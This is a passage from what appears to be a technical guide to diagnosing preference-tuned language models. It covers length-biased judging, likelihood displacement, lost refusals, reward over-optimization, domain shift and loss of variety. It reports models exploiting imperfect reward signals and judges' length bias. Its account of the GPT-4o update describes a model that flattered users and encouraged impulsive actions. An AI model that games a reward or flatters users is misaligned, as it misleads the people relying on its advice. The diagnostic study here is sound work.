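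Maiya and colleagues also report that the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models given a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) when users tried to make them drop the role. They found that the training had little or no effect on common benchmark scores. In one example, they asked several versions of Llama where to buy steroids. All of them declined, but the original did so in five words, while the loving version gently suggested healthier options.

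They added the character to finished chat models and did no further training. It is unclear whether the character would survive a long run of RLVR, though Olmo 3's falling chat scores suggest that it might fade. A developer who wants both the character and RLVR could train the character last, or include some prompts in the reinforcement learning stage for which a judge scores how well the answer fits the written traits.

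## Finding what went wrong in a tuned model

Preference tuning can improve a model's answers on average while damaging something nobody measured. Comparing the tuned model with the SFT checkpoint is the most useful check, because any difference between them comes from the preference stage.

### Comparing the model with its SFT checkpoint

The first check is a blind comparison. Both models answer the same held-out prompts with the same chat template and sampling settings. A person or a judge model then sees each pair of answers in random order and picks the better one without knowing which model wrote it. If the tuned model wins 55% of 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the two models could easily be equally good. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin is about three points.

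If the judge likes long answers, a model can win more often just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, worked out a correction for this. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the model's answers with one from a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model + c × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction)

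The first term is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline, the second is the effect of length, and the third accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length difference to zero gives the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if the model term is 0.1, c is 0.7, the instruction term is zero and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer, the raw win rate is sigmoid(0.1 + 0.53), or 65%. The length-controlled win rate is sigmoid(0.1), or 52%.

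To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be either concise or detailed. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed, while its length-controlled win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's (a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94), though with only 38 models that improvement could be due to chance. The correction is incomplete, since an older GPT-4's length-controlled win rate still rose from 21.6% to 33.8% when it was told to be detailed instead of concise. Some of that rise may be deserved, because detail can improve an answer. The method also does not correct for any preference the judge has for lists, bold text or a confident tone.

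A win rate can rise while an ability gets worse, as maths did when Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat. The developer should therefore run the same tests of knowledge and reasoning on the model before and after preference tuning. Testing refusals requires two sets of prompts, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. The second set should contain harmless requests that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

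Someone also has to read the answers. Reading 50 pairs side by side can reveal repeated phrases, flattery or an odd tone that no benchmark covers. Reading several answers to the same prompt shows whether they have all become alike.

### Why the training log isn't enough

The DPO loss and pair accuracy in the training log measure how the policy scores two existing answers. Both can improve while the answers the policy writes itself, the only ones users see, get worse.

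In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, then had GPT-4 judge the summaries. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the pair accuracy was closely related to the win rate. IPO's accuracy was weakly related to it, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

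The logged accuracy also compares log-ratios instead of probabilities. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often tuned models give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Zephyr's DPO model scored 42% on one of them, although Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfect solution to its training objective would typically score about 99%. They found that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order.

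These figures look worse than they are because chosen answers are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. Averaging over tokens raises Zephyr's score to 54%. Chen and colleagues also don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rises with the win rate while the policy is close to the reference model, but that the two move in opposite directions once the policy has drifted too far.

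### When chosen answers become less probable

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as with the earlier log-ratios of −2 and −6. A log-ratio of −2 makes the chosen answer about a seventh as probable as it was before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in probability *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability goes to other answers. This is harmless if those answers are rewordings of the chosen one, but they can also mean the opposite.

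Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

To choose a token, the model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each token in the vocabulary by how closely that token's own vector lines up with it. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the chosen token is "No" and the rejected token is "Never", both express negation, so the subtraction removes much of what makes "No" different from "Yes".

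Here is a toy version in which the first coordinate represents negation and the second represents emphasis. The direction of the update is (1, 0) − (1.5, 1) = (−0.5, −1), and each token's score changes by the product of that direction and the token's vector:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −0.50 | 85% | 75% |
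| Never (rejected) | (1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.50 | 10% | 24% |

The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", so the DPO loss has fallen, but both have lost probability to "Yes".

#### Lost refusals

Preference tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The preference data ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Training instead lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

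In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO was therefore lowering the probability of one refusal to favour a very similar one, and some of that probability went to answers that complied. The models had written these answers themselves, so on-policy data doesn't prevent the problem.

To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues developed the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let H be the sum of the model's internal vectors across the tokens of an answer. Then

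CHES = H_chosen · H_rejected − H_chosen · H_chosen

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. Researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The chosen answers' probability rose after training on the lowest-scoring pairs, while higher-scoring pairs made it fall, and it fell further as the score increased. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a simpler measure of similarity, didn't predict this drop in probability.

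#### Where the probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another cause, the *squeezing effect*. Pushing down a token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable token gains the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one large training step pushes down the last one. The probabilities become about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The two middle tokens lose about a third of their probability, although no training example penalized them. If the same step pushes down the 70% token instead, the other three all gain probability.

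The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer is one the model would almost never write, which is common when the pairs come from other models. This is another argument for training on the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad answers, so the effect isn't limited to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

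Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the probability of every answer they tracked fell, including rewordings of the chosen answer. That probability moved to the model's most probable token at each position, and the total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63. A model that concentrates this much probability on its top tokens is more likely to get stuck repeating a phrase. But they trained for eight epochs, and most developers train for one, so the effect should be smaller in an ordinary run.

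#### When to worry and what to change

It is normal for the chosen answers to become somewhat less probable. If the reference model has already learned to imitate them, their average log-ratio is roughly minus a KL divergence. This can't be positive, so it falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first improved as this average fell, then got worse. The chosen answers don't always become less probable, since training on Razin and colleagues' least similar pairs made them more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites a similar argument to claim that DPO inevitably makes them less probable. The fall is worrying when it comes with fewer refusals, repeated phrases or a lower win rate.

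One remedy is to add a small SFT term:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(chosen)

The second term rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable, so the policy now incurs a penalty if it lowers the loss by making both answers less probable. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the model lost the refusals again. A simpler first step would be to keep only pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies. Switching to IPO is unlikely to help, because Razin and colleagues saw displacement with it too.

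Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers probable enough for DPO to push down without squeezing the probability of everything else. Before DPO, the model trained this way won only 47% of comparisons with a model whose SFT used only the chosen answers. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% as judged by ChatGPT and 60% as judged by Claude 3. The method makes sense only when the rejected answers are reasonably good, since a model trained on harmful answers may not fully unlearn them.

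Newer proposals change the training method. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* reduces how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to updates that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimization method that avoids such regions. Filtering and an SFT term are easier to try first.

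### When quality falls as the score rises

A model can also get worse through *over-optimization*, when training pushes it too far towards an imperfect measure of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses, trained a second reward model on those labels, and trained the policy against the second model. This let them measure how the gold score changed as the policy earned more reward from the second model.

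For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score roughly follows

gold score = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

Here the score starts at zero, KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and a and b depend on factors such as the reward model's size and the amount of its training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7, then falls back to zero by the time the divergence reaches 55.

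The decline happens partly because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers. It may also have learned something false from the labels, for instance that confident answers are better. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit either error, but it penalizes good and bad changes alike.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same pattern appears. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of beta. For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a small beta often did best after only a quarter of an epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter one was more robust, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula fit the results well, but a quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

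DPO can make answers that weren't in the training data more probable, partly because its loss is computed only from the answers in the preference pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, both sequences became less probable, and some that weren't in the data became more probable.

To find the right amount of drift, the developer can train with several values of beta, save a checkpoint every quarter of an epoch, and measure each checkpoint's KL divergence from the SFT model and its blind win rate against it. Suppose checkpoints with divergences of 5, 10, 20 and 40 win 58%, 63%, 62% and 54% of comparisons. The second is the best choice because the third drifted twice as far without winning more often. The best stopping point varies between models. Zephyr, for example, did best with three epochs of DPO.

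In RLHF, a developer can't find the reward model's errors from its own scores, so people, or a judge trained on different data, need to compare checkpoints. If the training reward keeps rising while the win rate in those comparisons falls, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint, then either raise beta or retrain the reward model on the policy's newer answers.

### Answers that keep getting longer

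When a tuned model's answers grow longer, the cause is usually in the preference labels. If the chosen answers are longer on average, the model can fit many pairs by learning to write more. DPO can exaggerate this because its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If training makes every token 1% more probable, the log-ratio of a 200-token answer rises by about 2, and that of a 50-token answer by only 0.5. A small change per token can therefore widen the gap between a long chosen answer and a short rejected one.

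Weaker models seem to rely more on length as a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward much better in their 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than in the larger ones, and better in runs that stayed close to the reference model. A large beta, which keeps the model close to the reference, therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn something more useful than length.

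The developer can look for the cause by plotting average answer length across checkpoints and checking how often the chosen answer is the longer one in the training pairs. If the raw win rate rises while the length-controlled win rate stays flat, the gains probably come mostly from longer answers. The most direct remedy is to balance the lengths in the data, as the Olmo team did by keeping only chat pairs of similar length. Another is to change the loss. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) separates the effect of extra length from the rest of an answer's likelihood, and reports better results with answers 10–40% shorter.

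Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still fell at high KL divergence, possibly faster than without the penalty. The policy can exploit other features once the penalty removes the advantage of longer responses.

### Agreeing with the user too much

Sycophancy can come from the labels in the same way. People often like answers that agree with them, so their ratings can reward agreement even when they are wrong. Suppose the nervous speaker plans to skip rehearsing and improvise. The speaker may give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises this plan, but would find out the next day that it was bad advice.

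The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

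Adding a reasonable signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.92 to 0.72. If they make up 40%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.78 to 0.68. The two replies tie at 30%, so a modest increase in weight can reverse which one the model learns to prefer.

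OpenAI's usual checks missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on that measure whether or not its advice is sound. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to check their impression. It released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

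OpenAI's account is good evidence of how the checks failed, but weaker evidence of the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the user ratings. It made several changes at once, and it says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases.

A developer can test for sycophancy by asking the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user confidently stating a wrong answer. The developer can also object to a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. If the tuned model changes its answers more often than the SFT checkpoint does, the developer can add pairs in which the chosen answer politely disagrees with a mistaken user, and give user ratings less weight. The tests should also include users who are right, because the model may learn from the new pairs to disagree with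 everyone.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and allowing behavioural problems to block a launch, even when the numbers look good.

### Poor results on new tasks

A model can do well on prompts like those in its preference data and badly elsewhere. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. They used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, and three pairs of tasks:

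| Training task | New task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Summarizing news articles | Win rate against human summaries |
| Answering engineering questions | Answering cooking questions | Win rate against preferred human answers |
| Handling requests about cybercrime | Handling requests about violence | Share of answers that a moderation tool doesn't flag |

GPT-5-nano judged the first two. On a sample of the questions, it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

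Summarization showed the largest differences. These are the win rates for Llama models that learned only from the Reddit data:

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO without SFT | 79.0% | 41.0% | 38.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

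DPO, PPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, but DPO did far better on Reddit. This makes DPO's gap about eight times GRPO's, which Karouzos and colleagues take as evidence that offline methods over-specialize. KTO and ORPO did transfer worse, but the table gives no reason to prefer GRPO to DPO for either task. PPO's negative gap isn't a strength, because its Reddit score fell well below the SFT model's. The paper is also inconsistent about whether SFT came before this DPO run, which makes a close comparison with GRPO difficult.

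Preparing the model for the new task often mattered more than the choice of method. SFT on news and then on Reddit, followed by DPO on the Reddit preferences, reached 65.6% on news. In *pseudo-labelling*, a larger teacher model wrote news summaries to use as the chosen answers, and the dataset's original summaries were the rejected ones. SFT on the teacher's summaries followed by DPO on these pairs reached 78.5%. But the SFT step alone reached 83.4%, so the benefit came from imitating the teacher, and DPO reduced it. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it.

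The teacher's general quality explains only part of this gain. When the teacher wrote Reddit summaries instead, DPO reached just 62.9% on news. Developers who expect a new kind of prompt should therefore collect examples of it before trying a different loss.

On questions and answers, the gap seemed close to zero, but a generic judge can fail to penalize an answer that is helpful but wrong for its audience. For example, a model trained on engineering questions explained the vegetables under a roasting turkey largely as a way to manage fat, smoke and fire risk. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the score of the DPO model trained on engineering fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

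In the safety tests, SFT on a teacher's safe answers brought Olmo to 95.6% on requests about violence, but adding DPO lowered this to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO both stayed above 95%. The drop under DPO resembles the lost refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't track answer probabilities, so the cause may be different. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime did badly on both kinds of request, at 43.9% and 39.5%, so the small gap between its scores reflects a general failure to learn safe behaviour.

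These results all come from English data, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one direction of transfer per task. Evaluations should report the score on each kind of prompt as well as the gap between the two scores, because a small gap can mean that the model does equally badly on both.

### Answers that all sound alike

Preference tuning concentrates probability on answers with high rewards, so some loss of variety is intended. With a small beta or after a long run, even a slight preference for one style can leave the model using only that style. A model with little variety may still have an excellent win rate, because a judge who sees one answer per prompt can't tell that the model's other answers to it are nearly identical.

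Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 texts from their Llama models. They defined it as one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. SFT on Reddit data gave a diversity of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for ORPO and 0.24 for DPO. With pseudo-labelling, diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the offline methods, but was 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

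Much of the collapse came from copying the teacher. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled models' summaries followed the same template, beginning with "The article discusses" and moving on to what the author argues and recommends. The teacher used this template at nearly the same rate, but it appeared in only 0.2% of human summaries. Summaries of articles on food fads, a Greek island and football technology all followed it. The models with the highest win rates on news had also lost the most variety.

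How much a loss of variety matters depends on the task. Sixteen summaries of one article should agree on the facts, but someone who asks for 16 opening lines for a speech wants them to differ. To check for lost variety, the developer can sample several answers per prompt from the SFT and tuned models, compare how similar each model's answers are to one another on average, and count common opening phrases. If variety has fallen too far, the developer can raise beta, stop training earlier, or use several writers for the chosen answers. For creative work, Karouzos and colleagues recommend SFT on a mixture of old and new tasks, and GRPO if the work also needs preference tuning.

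### Matching symptoms to remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals of harmful requests | Chosen and rejected answers are too similar | Refusal rate; log-probability of chosen answers | Remove similar pairs; add an SFT term |
| Repeated phrases | DPO pushes down answers the model would rarely write | Log-probability of the model's most likely tokens | Use the model's own answers; train for less time |
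| Win rate rises, then falls | Over-optimization | Independent win rate against KL divergence | Use an earlier checkpoint; raise beta; improve the labels |
| Answers get longer without getting better | Labels favour length | Length-controlled win rate; share of pairs with a longer chosen answer | Balance lengths; use a length-adjusted loss |
| The model gives in to mistaken users | Labels or user ratings reward agreement | Same question with and without the user's wrong opinion | Add pairs that reward correct disagreement; give ratings less weight |
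| Maths or knowledge scores fall | The preference data covers only chat | Same benchmarks on the SFT checkpoint | Mix in prompts for the lost ability |
| Good results on familiar prompts only | The training data covers too few kinds of task | Separate scores for each kind of prompt | Add SFT examples or preference pairs for the new task |
| Answers all sound alike | Too much drift, or chosen answers from one writer | Similarity between several answers to each prompt | Raise beta; use more writers |
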